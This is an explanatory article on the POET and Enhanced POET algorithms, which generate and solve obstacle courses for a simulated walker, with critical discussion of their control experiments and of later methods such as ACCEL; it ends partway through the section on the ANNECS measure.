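# POET and Enhanced POET: algorithms that invent their own training environments

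## How the original POET works

POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, is an algorithm that invents training environments and trains agents to master them within a single run. Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley developed it at Uber AI Labs and released it in January 2019. They tested it on a simulated two-legged walker, for which it created harder and harder obstacle courses. A peer-reviewed version, *POET* (2019), appeared that July at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation.

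POET belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. A person usually picks the environment. For example, researchers chose Go and the Atari games as challenges, then spent years building programs that could beat them. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), Wang, Lehman and colleagues set out to build an algorithm that finds its own problems. They were inspired by natural evolution, a continuous process that produced both the problem of reaching leaves high in a tree and a solution, the giraffe. Researchers call such a process open-ended because it keeps producing new and increasingly complex things without a fixed final goal.

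POET also had a practical motive. Many tasks are too hard to learn from scratch but become learnable after a good curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that usually runs from easier to harder. *POET*, the company's announcement of the work (Wang, Stanley and Clune, 2019), compares this with schooling, where pupils need the foundations before the advanced material. But nobody knows the right curriculum for a really hard task. It may include stepping stones, which are skills or tasks that lead to harder ones in ways nobody could have predicted. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates the difficulty with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push the fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. A learner rewarded only for getting its fingers further apart will never find the way out.

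### What POET took from earlier algorithms

Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search, an evolutionary method that ignores the goal and rewards behaviours unlike those it has already seen. At first, a simulated biped earns credit for falling over in new ways. Once it has exhausted the easy ways to fall, it has to stay up for a while, and eventually walk, to do something new. The method scores each new behaviour by its average distance from its nearest neighbours in the current population and an archive of past discoveries. POET applies almost the same calculation to obstacle courses instead of behaviours.

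POET took the practice of moving solutions between problems from a second forerunner, *Innovation Engines* (2015), in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved pictures that an image-recognition network would confidently assign to a particular category. Their algorithm kept the best picture so far in each category. Whenever it made a variant of one of these pictures, it tried the variant in every category, so a picture that began as an attempt at one object could become the best example of a very different one. Good pictures often had ancestors in categories that seemed unrelated. This movement between categories is goal-switching, which POET calls transfer.

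The image categories stayed the same, as did the mazes and walking tasks of novelty search. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, let the problems evolve as well. Their algorithm, MCC, evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that try to get through them. An earlier paper, *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016), describes a minimal criterion as the least that an organism must accomplish before it may have offspring, in contrast to the usual competition for the highest fitness. In MCC, a network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. Stanley later explained at a workshop, reported in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), that he also capped how many networks could qualify by solving any one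 maze, which kept them from all crowding onto the easiest. Over a single run, the mazes grew more complex and the networks continued to solve them.

The POET paper identifies two weaknesses in MCC. Once a network has solved a maze, MCC applies no pressure to solve it better. MCC also keeps a new problem only if an existing network can already solve it. Suppose an agent has mastered an environment *E*, and a random change to *E* produces a slightly harder environment, *E′*, that no current agent can solve. A little more training might be enough, but MCC discards *E′* before that can happen, so difficulty can rise only by drift. POET keeps *E′* if the agent's first attempt suggests that it could learn the rest, and then trains the agent there.

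### The walker and its courses

The test bed is a modified version of Bipedal Walker Hardcore, an environment from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of reinforcement-learning tasks. The walker has a hull and two legs, with motors at each hip and knee. *Getting AI to create itself* (Heaven, 2021) describes one of POET's walkers as a stick figure with a wedge-shaped head that shuffles along in a half crouch, dragging a knee. Wang liked to leave the program running overnight and told Heaven that he didn't know what to expect in the morning.

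A small neural network controls each walker. It takes 24 inputs: ten readings from rangefinders that sense the terrain, and fourteen numbers describing the body, such as its speed, the angles of its joints and whether each foot touches the ground. Two hidden layers of 40 units each turn these into four outputs, one per motor. With the usual bias terms that makes about 2,800 adjustable weights, tiny by any modern standard. At each time step the walker receives

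$$
r =
\begin{cases}
-100, & \text{if it falls} \\
130\,\Delta x - 5\,\Delta\text{hull angle} - 0.00035\,\text{torque}, & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here Δ*x* is the distance the walker has moved forward. The other two terms are small penalties for tilting the hull and using the motors. An attempt ends when the walker falls, reaches the far end or runs out of time after 2,000 steps, and its score is the sum of the rewards. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230, which rules out very inefficient gaits.

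Under this reward, a walker that stops at the edge of a wide gap keeps the points it has earned, while one that jumps and misses loses 100 points. Stopping can therefore be a local optimum, meaning that any small change in behaviour lowers the score even though a very different behaviour would score much higher.

POET builds each course from an encoding, a short list of numbers that mutation can change. The numbers govern stumps, gaps, stairs and the roughness of the ground:

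| Parameter | Value at first mutation | Later mutation step | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height (a range) | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Gap width (a range) | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| Stair height (a range) | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Number of stairs | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness | random, 0 to 0.6 | random, 0 to 0.6 | 10.0 |

Where the table gives a range, the program picks each obstacle's size at random from that range, so two courses with the same encoding can differ in their details. POET also stores a random seed with each encoding so that it can rebuild exactly the same course later. The experimenters switched off some obstacle types in several experiments. The maximum values limit how hard a course can get, and this hand-set list of obstacles later proved a bottleneck.

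### How one agent learns

POET trains its walkers with a form of evolution strategies (ES) popularised by Salimans and colleagues in 2017. ES tries many slightly different versions of a network on the course and shifts the network's weights towards the versions that scored well. It does not require any information about the simulator's inner workings.

Write *θ* for the network's current weights and *E*(*θ*) for its score on course *E*. ES draws *n* random vectors *ε*₁, …, *ε*ₙ from a standard normal distribution, scales them by a noise level *σ*, and adds each one to *θ* to make a variant. After scoring every variant it updates the weights:

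$$
\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\theta_t + \sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i
$$

The formula multiplies each random nudge by the score it produced, adds up the results and moves the weights a small step in the direction of the sum. The learning rate *α* sets the size of the step. For example, if there is a single weight, and a nudge of +1 scores 150 while a nudge of −1 scores 100, the sum is (+1 × 150) + (−1 × 100) = 50, so the weight goes up.

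More formally, ES is designed to raise the average score of networks drawn from a normal distribution centered on *θ*, and the sum estimates the gradient of that average. The standard derivation multiplies each score by the gradient, with respect to *θ*, of the log-probability of drawing that variant. For a normal distribution, this gradient is *ε*ᵢ/*σ*, which explains the *σ* in the rule's denominator.

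Each update in POET uses 512 variants. During training, the noise level falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001. To make the estimate less noisy, the program replaces raw scores with ranks before summing. It then passes the result through Adam, a common method for adjusting step sizes. Nothing else in POET depends on ES, and its designers expected other reinforcement-learning methods to work in place of ES.

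### Inventing and filtering courses

A run begins with one environment-agent pair: a flat course and a network with random weights. At each iteration, every agent takes one ES step in its own environment. At longer intervals, POET creates new courses and tests whether agents would do better in other environments. In the runs described in *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), it tried to create new courses every 150 iterations and to transfer agents between environments every 25.

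POET makes new courses by modifying existing ones. A course can be a parent if its agent scores at least 200, which generally means that the walker can reach the end, though perhaps not efficiently enough to score 230. POET excludes courses with lower scores because their variants would probably waste computing time. It copies randomly chosen qualified parents until it has 512 candidate children. Each child has some or all of its obstacle parameters raised or lowered, gets a new seed, and starts with a clone of its parent's agent.

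Most of these child courses may be useless, so POET discards the bad ones with its own minimal criterion. The cloned agent attempts each child course, and POET keeps the course as a candidate only if the agent scores between 50 and 300.

To illustrate the filter with made-up scores, suppose a parent course has stumps between 0.0 and 0.4 high, and its agent scores 210, enough to qualify. Mutation raises both ends of the range by one step, to 0.2 and 0.6. Three possible children share this new range but have different seeds, so their stumps differ in height and position. On the first child, the cloned agent trips almost at once and scores 20, so POET drops the course as too hard. On the third, the stumps happen to be easy to clear and the agent scores 310, so POET drops the course as too easy. On the second, the agent scores 120, which shows progress but leaves a good deal to learn, so POET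 keeps the course. MCC would have rejected it if no other agent in the population could solve it.

The two limits are rules of thumb. The upper limit of 300 is well above the 230 needed for a solution, so POET can admit a course that its agent already solves. The lower limit is also an imperfect check, because it measures progress on the first attempt and not whether the rest of the course is possible. A walker might collect 50 points and then stop before a gap that no amount of training would get it across. Such a course would pass the filter, and its agent would train on it without solving it until the course grew old enough for POET to remove it.

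### Choosing among the survivors

More children may survive the filter than POET has room for, so it ranks them by novelty. Let *e*(*E*) be the encoding of a candidate course and *S* the set of the five most similar encodings among all courses that POET has admitted so far, including those it has since retired. The candidate's novelty is its mean distance from those five:

$$
N(E) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \in S} \lVert e(E) - e(E_j) \rVert_2
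$$

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. In the stump example, each end of the range moved by 0.2, so the child lies √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, from its parent. If the other four nearest courses were much further away, the child would rank high. Keeping retired courses in the comparison makes POET less likely to reinvent them.

The original POET calculates a course's novelty from the numbers that describe the course, whereas novelty search compares what agents do. Two courses can therefore count as very different by this formula even if a walker can cross both with the same gait.

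The 2019 paper contradicts itself on this step. According to its description of the experiments, POET admits the lowest-scoring children first when there are too many, but in the supplement's text and pseudocode, it ranks them by novelty. Taking the lowest scores favours difficulty, while ranking by novelty favours variety. Most of the evidence points to novelty. The paper's general description of the algorithm gives priority to the most novel candidates, and Wang and colleagues describe the original POET the same way in the company announcement and again in 2020. The papers don't explain the sentence about low scores, which may be left over from an earlier version or may describe something the experiments did in addition.

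POET then works down the ranking. Before admitting a child, it tests whether any other agent in the population does better on it than the cloned agent, and it gives the child the best agent it finds. It then repeats the 50-to-300 test with that agent's score. If another walker in the example had scored 305 on the second child, POET would have rejected the course because the population already had the skill needed for it.

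POET stops admitting children once it reaches a preset number. It also limits the number of active courses, to 20 in the main experiments. When new courses push the total above this limit, POET removes the oldest ones, whether or not their agents have solved them. Age is a crude criterion, but using it gives agents some time to train on every new course before it can be removed. When POET removes a course, the paired agent stops training too, so its useful skills survive only if a copy or descendant of the agent is already paired with another course.

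### Moving agents between courses

Transfer spreads skills from one environment to another. Suppose one walker has learned to stop at the edge of every gap, while another, trained among high stumps, has learned to jump. Further ES steps may never break the first walker's habit, but replacing it with a copy of the second could solve the problem immediately. Nobody has to guess beforehand that stumps are good preparation for gaps.

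POET makes no attempt to predict which exchanges will work. For each target course it takes the agents from all the other active courses and tries every one in two ways:

- In a *direct transfer* the agent attempts the target course exactly as it is.
- In a *proposal transfer* the agent first takes one ES step on the target course, in case its skill needs a slight adjustment to the new ground, and the adjusted version makes the attempt.

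POET picks the highest-scoring agent from both groups. If that agent outscores the target course's current one, a copy of it takes over the course, while the original keeps training on its own course. POET resets the copy's learning rate and noise level to their initial values so that it can make large changes again as it adapts.

POET can transfer agents between courses in any direction, including from a child course back to its parent, whereas an ordinary curriculum passes skills only from each task to the next. With transfer switched off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class.

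This testing takes a lot of computation. With 20 active courses, a full round involves 380 proposals (19 visiting agents for each course), and each proposal needs its own ES step with 512 trial walks. A normal round of training needs only 20 such steps. Because the trials are independent, POET can spread them over many processors. Each experiment ran on 256 processor cores.

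## Whether POET's own curriculum was needed

A POET run produces a set of hard courses and an agent for each. Wang and colleagues argue that other kinds of training could not have produced those agents. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. POET created certain courses and trained agents that solved them.
2. ES fails on the same courses when it trains a new agent on them from scratch.
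3. A conventional curriculum, which leads one agent from flat ground to the target course in small steps, fails on the harder ones.
4. Without transfer, POET itself solves no courses of the hardest class.
5. Therefore, training along many paths at once, with transfer between them, reaches skills that the other methods miss.

The experiments support all four premises, but only in comparison with the alternatives that Wang and colleagues tried. A later method, ACCEL, generated courses in the hardest class while training only one agent, though the agent solved few of them.

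### Training on the hard course directly

Wang and colleagues first picked five courses that POET had created and solved. Three each had one type of obstacle: wide gaps, rough hills or high stumps. The other two were a steep staircase and a rough course that mixed gaps with stumps. On each course they trained five new walkers with ES for up to 16,000 steps, twice as long as David Ha had allowed in earlier work with the same simulator.

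No walker came close to the 230 points needed to solve an environment. The best scores were 17.9 on the gaps, 39.6 on the rough hills, 13.6 on the stumps, 24.0 on the staircase and 19.2 on the mixed course.

The walkers had learned to freeze in front of obstacles. On the gap course, for example, one slowly lowered a foot to the bottom of the first wide gap and balanced there until time ran out. The 100-point penalty for falling creates this local optimum. Unless a few of the random variants clear the gap, ES moves the weights away from jumping.

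ES had already done well on the original Bipedal Walker Hardcore course, which has similar but much easier obstacles. So ES could train this kind of walker, but it got stuck when the obstacles were large from the start.

### A curriculum with a single path

Wang and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, starting with small obstacles and enlarging them. Their "direct-path" curriculum starts on flat ground and builds toward one target course at a time. For each new course, each obstacle parameter has an equal chance of staying the same or rising by one mutation step, until it reaches the target's value. The agent moves on when it scores 200, the same score POET requires before it generates new courses from an existing one.

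The targets came from three POET runs, which used gaps, stumps and rough ground. Each run lasted up to 25,200 iterations and took about 10 days on 256 processor cores. Wang and colleagues sorted the solved courses by how many of these thresholds they met:

| Feature | Original Hardcore course | POET's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the stump-height range | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Top of the gap-width range | 3.0 | 6.0 |
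| Roughness | 1.0 | 4.5 |

A course that meets one threshold is "challenging", one that meets two is "very challenging", and one that meets all three is "extremely challenging". POET needed more iterations to solve courses at the higher levels. Counting from when it created the course, it took an average of 638 iterations for a challenging course, 1,180 for a very challenging one and 2,178 for an extremely challenging one.

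Wang and colleagues randomly drew two targets per level from each run, 18 in all. The direct-path curriculum got five attempts at each target. Each attempt could use as many ES steps as POET had spent on the target and its direct line of ancestors, taking transfers into account.

To measure how close an attempt came, they compared the target with the most similar course that the control had solved. Five numbers describe each course: its roughness and the top and bottom of its gap and stump ranges. The distance between courses *A* and *B* is

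$$
d(A,B) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}}\left\lVert \frac{e(A)-e(B)}{e_{\max}} \right\rVert_2
$$

where *e* is the list of five numbers and the division scales each number by a maximum value (8 for roughness and gaps, 3 for stumps). A distance of 0 means that the settings match, and 1 is the distance from flat ground to a course with every setting at its maximum. For example, if the control matched a target except that both ends of its stump range were 1.2 too low, the distance would be about 0.25.

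The control often solved the challenging targets. It failed on the very challenging and extremely challenging ones, and it fell short by a significantly greater distance at each harder level. Its success on the easier targets shows that it was a working curriculum rather than a straw man.

Still, the control differs from POET in several ways, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The control has one agent, one path and no transfer. It also lacks POET's filter, so its random increases may produce a jump in difficulty that POET would have rejected.

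### Switching off transfer

To isolate the effect of transfer, Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with transfer disabled and everything else unchanged. These runs solved no extremely challenging courses, while the runs with transfer solved courses at all three difficulty levels.

They also sampled 1,000 possible courses from each level and measured the distance from each to the nearest course that POET had solved. The runs with transfer covered the space of courses significantly better than the runs without it. The reported p-value is below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but it reflects the thousands of sampled points, and there were only three runs of each kind.

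Extra computation may explain part of the difference. With 20 active courses, a full round of transfer tests needs 380 ES steps. If POET held a round every 25 iterations, which roughly fits the number of attempts reported, ordinary training took 500 ES steps between rounds. Transfer would then have raised the total by about three quarters. Wang and colleagues don't report giving the other runs extra training to compensate. But most of the extra computation went into agents that POET tested once and discarded, so it seems unlikely to account for the whole effect.

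In the three main runs, POET tried to replace a course's agent about 19,000 times per run, and 49% to 54% of these attempts succeeded. This success rate overstates how often skills move between courses. In 2020, Wang and colleagues concluded that many of the replacements were probably false positives, in which the new agent won by luck. With a stricter test, the rate fell to about 22%, and POET still reached the same difficulty levels.

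One run shows how a transfer can help. The agent on the original flat course learned to shuffle forward in a crouch, almost kneeling. At iteration 400, POET created a child course with small stumps, and the child's agent inherited the crouch. It kept tripping over the stumps until, after several hundred more iterations, it learned to stand up and jump over them. At iteration 1,175, POET copied this agent back to the flat course, where it developed a faster gait that used less energy.

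Wang and colleagues trained the crouching walker on flat ground for 3,000 iterations without transfer to check whether it would have stood up anyway. It kept its crouch and scored 309, compared with 349 for the upright walker after the same amount of training. Stumps helped, although a person designing a curriculum for flat ground would probably not include them. But the crouching walker had also passed the 230-point threshold, so transfer improved a solution here rather than making an unsolved course solvable.

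### The 2020 repetition

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Enhanced POET, whose terrain can take far more varied shapes. For each of five runs, they listed the courses in the order POET had solved them. They then chose one course from each of the first, middle and last 10% of the list, taking the one with the lowest initial score as a sign of difficulty, which gave 15 targets in total.

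This time they tested both ES and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that improves an agent through a series of limited updates. They tuned PPO with a grid search on three of the targets. They used each method to train agents both directly on the target and through a new single-path curriculum, which multiplies the height of the ground by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. The agent starts on flat ground, and every bump in the target grows slowly in place. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 300 control runs.

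The controls solved early targets but fell well short of POET on middle and late ones. PPO solved some of the middle targets, so which targets the controls can solve depends partly on the training method. According to Wang and colleagues, neither ES nor PPO could solve any of the late targets.

This is stronger evidence than the 2019 experiments alone because it includes a second training method and a smoother curriculum. It also makes it less likely that POET's advantage came from a peculiarity of the original obstacles.

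### Limits of the comparisons

In both papers the targets are courses that POET had already solved, which biases the comparison in POET's favor. If two algorithms each solved 100 hard courses with little overlap, either one would look much worse when tested on the other's courses. Wang and colleagues explain that some after-the-fact analysis is often necessary because an open-ended algorithm isn't trying to do well on any target chosen in advance. That is a fair reason, but it doesn't remove the bias. An alternative test would fix a set of hard courses beforehand and count how many each method solves.

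The bias probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because they were so consistent. All 25 direct ES runs in 2019 scored below 40, and the single-path curricula did worse as the targets got harder.

Each target also has only one POET score, since every course is unique. For its significance tests, the 2019 paper therefore treats that score as the center of POET's score distribution and tests whether the control's average is lower. The results show that the control did worse than one successful agent, but not how often POET would reach a similar course if it were run again.

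The controls' computing budget is also disputable. Each control received as much computation as POET had used on the target's lineage, which in 2020 included the transfer attempts into the ancestral courses. But nobody knew in advance which lineage would succeed, so POET trained up to 20 agents at a time. A researcher who wanted to solve one course could use the whole run's budget on it, for example by restarting training many times or trying many curricula. The lineage budget is reasonable for comparing the computation used by one successful path with that used by a control, but it is too small for deciding which method makes the best use of 10 days on 256 cores.

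The failure of two single-path curricula doesn't show that every such curriculum would fail. POET's family tree records a sequence of courses and transfers that did work, so a useful control would be to train one new agent on the ancestors of a late target, in order. If the agent succeeded, POET's many paths would have been needed to discover the curriculum but not to learn from it. Neither paper reports this experiment.

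The controls are good evidence that POET found skills that ordinary training was unlikely to find with the same amount of computation, but they don't show that its population of agents was necessary.

### ACCEL and the case for a single agent

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, kept POET's practice of mutating courses but removed its population of agents. Their algorithm is called ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. It trains one agent with PPO and replaces POET's 50-to-300 filter with regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a course and the score the agent gets:

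$$
\text{regret}(\pi, E) = V_E(\pi^*) - V_E(\pi)
$$

Here *π* is the current agent, *π*\* is the best possible agent for course *E*, and *V* is an agent's expected score. If the current agent scores 120 where 300 is possible, its regret is 180. Regret is close to zero on a course the agent has mastered. It is also zero on a course where no agent could get past the first gap and the current one already scores as high as possible. Courses with high regret are therefore hard for the agent but leave it room to improve.

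In practice, nobody knows the best achievable score, so ACCEL estimates regret from the agent's own predictions. During training, PPO also learns to predict how much reward the agent will collect from each moment onwards. For each step *t* of an attempt, ACCEL adds up the errors in those predictions from that step onwards:

$$
A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots
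$$

Here *δ*ₜ is the prediction error at step *t*, which is positive when things go better than expected. The constants *γ* and *λ* give less weight to errors further in the future. ACCEL replaces every negative *A*ₜ with zero and averages the results over the whole attempt to estimate regret. The estimate is high when the agent sometimes does better than it predicted, which suggests the agent has more to learn.

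This is a rough substitute for regret. Jiang (2023) warns in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that such estimates tend to be too low, because they depend on what the current agent has achieved, not on what the best agent could achieve. For example, if a walker always freezes at a gap and correctly predicts its low score, the estimate may be near zero even though another walker could jump across.

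ACCEL starts with easy courses and stores those with high estimated regret. It trains the agent on stored courses, makes small random changes to them, and tests the agent on the edited versions. It then stores any edited course with high estimated regret. The whole process fits on one graphics processor.

To compare ACCEL with POET, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained ten agents with ACCEL, using POET's five-number course description and difficulty thresholds. As training went on, extremely challenging courses made up a growing share of ACCEL's store. ACCEL produced these courses without a population of agents, transfer or any reward for novelty.

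But "extremely challenging" describes a weaker achievement for ACCEL than for POET. The 2019 POET results count only courses that POET solved, whereas ACCEL can keep a course in its store because the agent still does badly on it.

In a separate test of how well agents solve courses, Parker-Holder and colleagues gave each agent 1,000 attempts at newly drawn, extremely challenging courses. ACCEL's agents solved 12% on average. Agents trained with two other curriculum methods solved far fewer. The figure was 1% for PLR, which also selects courses by estimated regret but doesn't edit them, and 2% for ALP-GMM, which favours settings where the agent's performance is changing fastest.

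They then rebuilt six extremely challenging settings from the diagrams in the 2019 POET paper. ACCEL's average success rate was between 0% and 3% on five of them and 12% on the sixth. According to Jiang, even the best results ranged from 0% on one setting to 31% on another. Nine of the ten agents solved at least one setting at least once in 100 attempts.

This was a harder test than the one POET's agents had passed. Each POET agent only had to cross the fixed course it had trained on, while ACCEL's agents faced a new layout on every attempt, with stumps and gaps of different sizes in different places. POET's agents weren't run on the new layouts, and they might have done badly too, since POET trains each agent to specialize in one environment, while ACCEL aims for a generalist that can cope with many. Parker-Holder and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and accept that POET's specialists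 may be able to solve courses that ACCEL's agent can't.

ACCEL's great advantage is that it needs far fewer simulated time steps than POET, but the paper gives two different figures for how many. The figure is less than 0.05% of POET's total in the introduction and less than 0.5% in the results. Jiang's thesis repeats both.

The larger figure fits the published settings. One POET run had up to 25,200 iterations, 20 agents, 512 trial walks per agent and 2,000 time steps per walk:

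$$
25{,}200 \times 20 \times 512 \times 2{,}000 \approx 5.2 \times 10^{11}
$$

This is an upper limit on POET's training steps, because many walks end early and the population starts small. ACCEL used 2.07 billion steps in its main walking experiment, about 0.4% of that limit. Counting POET's transfer tests as well could lower the share to roughly 0.2%, still well above 0.05%. The direct comparison with POET used 50,000 training updates instead of 30,000, so it probably needed about 3.5 billion steps, or 0.7% of the limit.

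Dropping the population accounts for only part of this saving. ACCEL trains with PPO and POET with ES, so the figures reflect differences in training method as well as curriculum. PPO can also do well here without any curriculum. When Parker-Holder and colleagues trained it directly on the original Hardcore course for a billion steps, it scored 239, about the same as ACCEL's 236, although ACCEL's agent had learned to handle a wider range of courses.

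ACCEL therefore weakens the claim that hard courses can emerge only when many agents exchange skills. It doesn't refute the claim that POET's specialists could do things a single agent could not. Like POET, ACCEL builds its own curriculum by mutating easy courses into harder ones, so it supports POET's more general idea.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use POET's terrain, but mostly to compare methods that train a single agent. *TRACED* (2025) refines how regret is estimated and tests the method on six courses kept out of training. After 10,000 updates, its agents matched or beat agents trained for 20,000 updates with a strengthened version of ACCEL. The method is clearly more efficient, but average scores on six courses don't show whether a single agent can match POET's specialists on their own courses. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses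 the same walker with ACCEL's settings and still counts a course as solved at 230 points.

Another possibility is that much of a curriculum's benefit comes from starting with easy courses, however the later ones are chosen. ACCEL's experiments give this some support. Across six test courses, PLR averaged 102.5 points. Adding edits to randomly drawn courses raised the average to 140.9, and starting from easy courses raised it to 202.8.

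*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) tested the idea on different terrain, with five simulated four-legged robots and 14 training methods, not including POET. One method drew random courses and shrank their obstacles to a tenth of full difficulty, without adjusting them to the robot's progress. After this training, a robot called Go1 solved 62% of fairly easy random test courses, compared with 54% after training with ACCEL and 35% after training on random courses at full difficulty.

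The order changed on types of terrain the robots had not seen in training. On the Go1 robot, ACCEL solved 45% and the easy-course method solved 39%. A hand-designed curriculum, which makes a course harder once the robot succeeds on it at least half the time, did about as well as ACCEL, at 46%. Across all five robots, the easy-course method was often among the best on random courses but never on unfamiliar terrain.

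## Enhanced POET and the claim of unbounded invention

The original POET used the same few hand-picked numbers to build its courses and to measure their novelty, so a different kind of obstacle could neither appear in a run nor count as new. Once POET had covered most of the combinations of these numbers that produced courses a walker could cross, it had little left to invent.

Wang and colleagues tried to remove this limit with Enhanced POET, which they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2020. They kept the main loop but changed how POET measures novelty, generates terrain and tests transfers. They also added a way to check whether a run is still producing anything new. The paper's title includes the phrase "unbounded invention".

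### Measuring novelty by ranking agents

The new measure of novelty is called PATA-EC, for Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization. It describes a course by how well different agents do on it, in four steps:

1. POET runs every agent on the course, including archived agents from retired courses, and records the scores.
2. It clips very low and very high scores to fixed limits, since an agent below the lower limit has simply failed and one above the upper limit has little left to learn.
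3. It replaces the scores with ranks.
4. It scales the ranks so that they run from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best.

This gives each course a list with one number per agent. The distance between two courses is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their lists, and a course's novelty is still its mean distance from its five nearest neighbours.

Suppose there are five agents, and a second course swaps the scores of the best and the worst:

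| Agent | Score on course 1 | Scaled rank | Score on course 2 | Scaled rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | −0.5 | 260 | 0.5 |
| B | 110 | −0.25 | 110 | −0.25 |
| C | 160 | 0 | 160 | 0 |
| D | 210 | 0.25 | 210 | 0.25 |
| E | 260 | 0.5 | 60 | −0.5 |

Only agents A and E contribute to the distance:

$$
\sqrt{(-0.5-0.5)^2 + (0.5-(-0.5))^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41
$$

If A and B had swapped places instead, the distance would be only 0.35. If every agent had scored five points lower on the second course than on the first, the order would be unchanged and the distance would be zero.

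A new ranking of the agents suggests a new kind of challenge because it shows that the course rewards a different ability. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that walks with one leg raised. It comes last on flat ground, where this gait wastes energy, but first among high stumps, where the raised leg clears the obstacles.

PATA-EC requires no knowledge of stumps or gaps, so it could work in any domain where agents receive scores. But its results depend on which agents are in the run. If no agent lifts its legs, stumps may trip them all equally and leave their ranking unchanged. PATA-EC also doesn't detect increases in difficulty that affect every agent equally, so POET has to control these through its minimal criterion.

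PATA-EC is more general than the hand-made measure, but on the original terrain POET needed 82.4% more ES steps with PATA-EC to reach the same diversity and difficulty. Wang and colleagues consider the hand-made measure the best anyone could expect on that terrain, because they designed it for those obstacles.

Evidence from another setting also suggests that rankings are useful. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) evolved opponents for three simple games: Pong, a cat chasing a mouse, and two pursuers chasing two evaders. Its algorithm evolves one side against a fixed set of opponents, then switches sides. The paper compared several ways of choosing the opponents, including a ranking method inspired by PATA-EC, a method based on how the matches looked, and random choice. Each method got 20 runs per game and the same number of trial matches.

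The ranking method produced stronger players. In the cat-and-mouse game, for instance, Anne and colleagues matched every mouse with the cat in each set that did best against it, then recorded the cats' worst result. A score above 0.5 means that the cat caught the mouse. The median was 0.81 for the ranking method and 0.47 for the method based on appearance, so the ranking method typically produced a set in which at least one cat could catch each mouse.

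The results for diversity were mixed, even though the diversity measure was based on rankings. The ranking method had the highest median on three of the six sides (two per game), and random choice beat it on the other three. Anne and colleagues also found that none of the games had a large variety of winning strategies. Their study supports rankings as a way to choose useful challenges, but it can't show whether rankings sustain invention over a long run.

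### Terrain drawn by a network

Enhanced POET generates the ground with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network separate from the one that controls the walker. The CPPN takes a horizontal position *x* and returns the height of the ground there, *y*. The program repeats this along the whole course and joins the points.

The networks start without hidden units and usually draw flat or sloping ground. An algorithm called NEAT then mutates them. It can change a network's weights, add or remove units and connections, and choose among simple functions such as a sine or a square. For example, a network that computes *y* = 0.1*x* draws a steady slope. If a mutation adds a sine unit, the result might be

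$$
y = 0.1x + 0.5\sin(3x)
$$

which puts waves on the slope. Further units can make the waves steeper, more irregular or different from one end of the course to the other.

CPPNs required a new measure of novelty. The original encodings all had the same entries, so POET could compare two of them by subtraction. Two CPPNs may have different numbers of units and connections, and networks that look quite different can produce almost the same terrain. PATA-EC avoids the problem because it does not compare the networks themselves.

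The new courses include jagged ground and sudden drops. According to Wang and colleagues, some agents learned to cross surfaces like dried lava flows, and others learned to brace for landing after a long fall. Wang and colleagues chose the 12 courses pictured in the paper by repeatedly adding the one furthest from those already picked, as measured by PATA-EC, so the pictured courses are not a typical sample.

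In theory, a large enough CPPN can generate any landscape with a single height at each position, at any resolution. This rules out tunnels and overhangs. It also can't generate moving platforms, doors or tasks other than getting to the far end.

### A stricter test for transfers

In the original POET, a visiting agent had to win only once, either before or after an ES fine-tuning step, so it could easily take over a course by luck. In Enhanced POET, the visitor has to beat the highest of the current agent's five most recent scores both before and after fine-tuning.

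To see how much this helps, suppose a visitor is exactly as good as the current agent, fine-tuning makes no difference, and luck alone decides every score. Under the old rule, the visitor has two chances to beat one score, so it wins two times in three. Under the new rule, its two scores must be the top two out of seven, which happens one time in 21.

The new rule also saves computation, because POET fine-tunes only the visitors that pass the first test. When Wang and colleagues tested the rule on the original terrain, POET reached the same difficulty levels with 79.7% of the computation it needed under the old rule. The success rate of replacement attempts fell from 50.4% to 22.3%, close to the 17.9% in Innovation Engines.

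The stricter test could reject an agent from another environment whose skill becomes useful only after a little fine-tuning. The results suggest that POET can do without such agents, but it performed poorly when Wang and colleagues removed fine-tuning altogether.

### Counting new courses

An open-ended algorithm has no final goal, so nobody can measure its progress by the distance left to go. Wang and colleagues proposed a running count instead, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

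- When POET creates the course, it is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every agent the run has produced so far, including archived ones.
- Some agent in the run eventually solves it.

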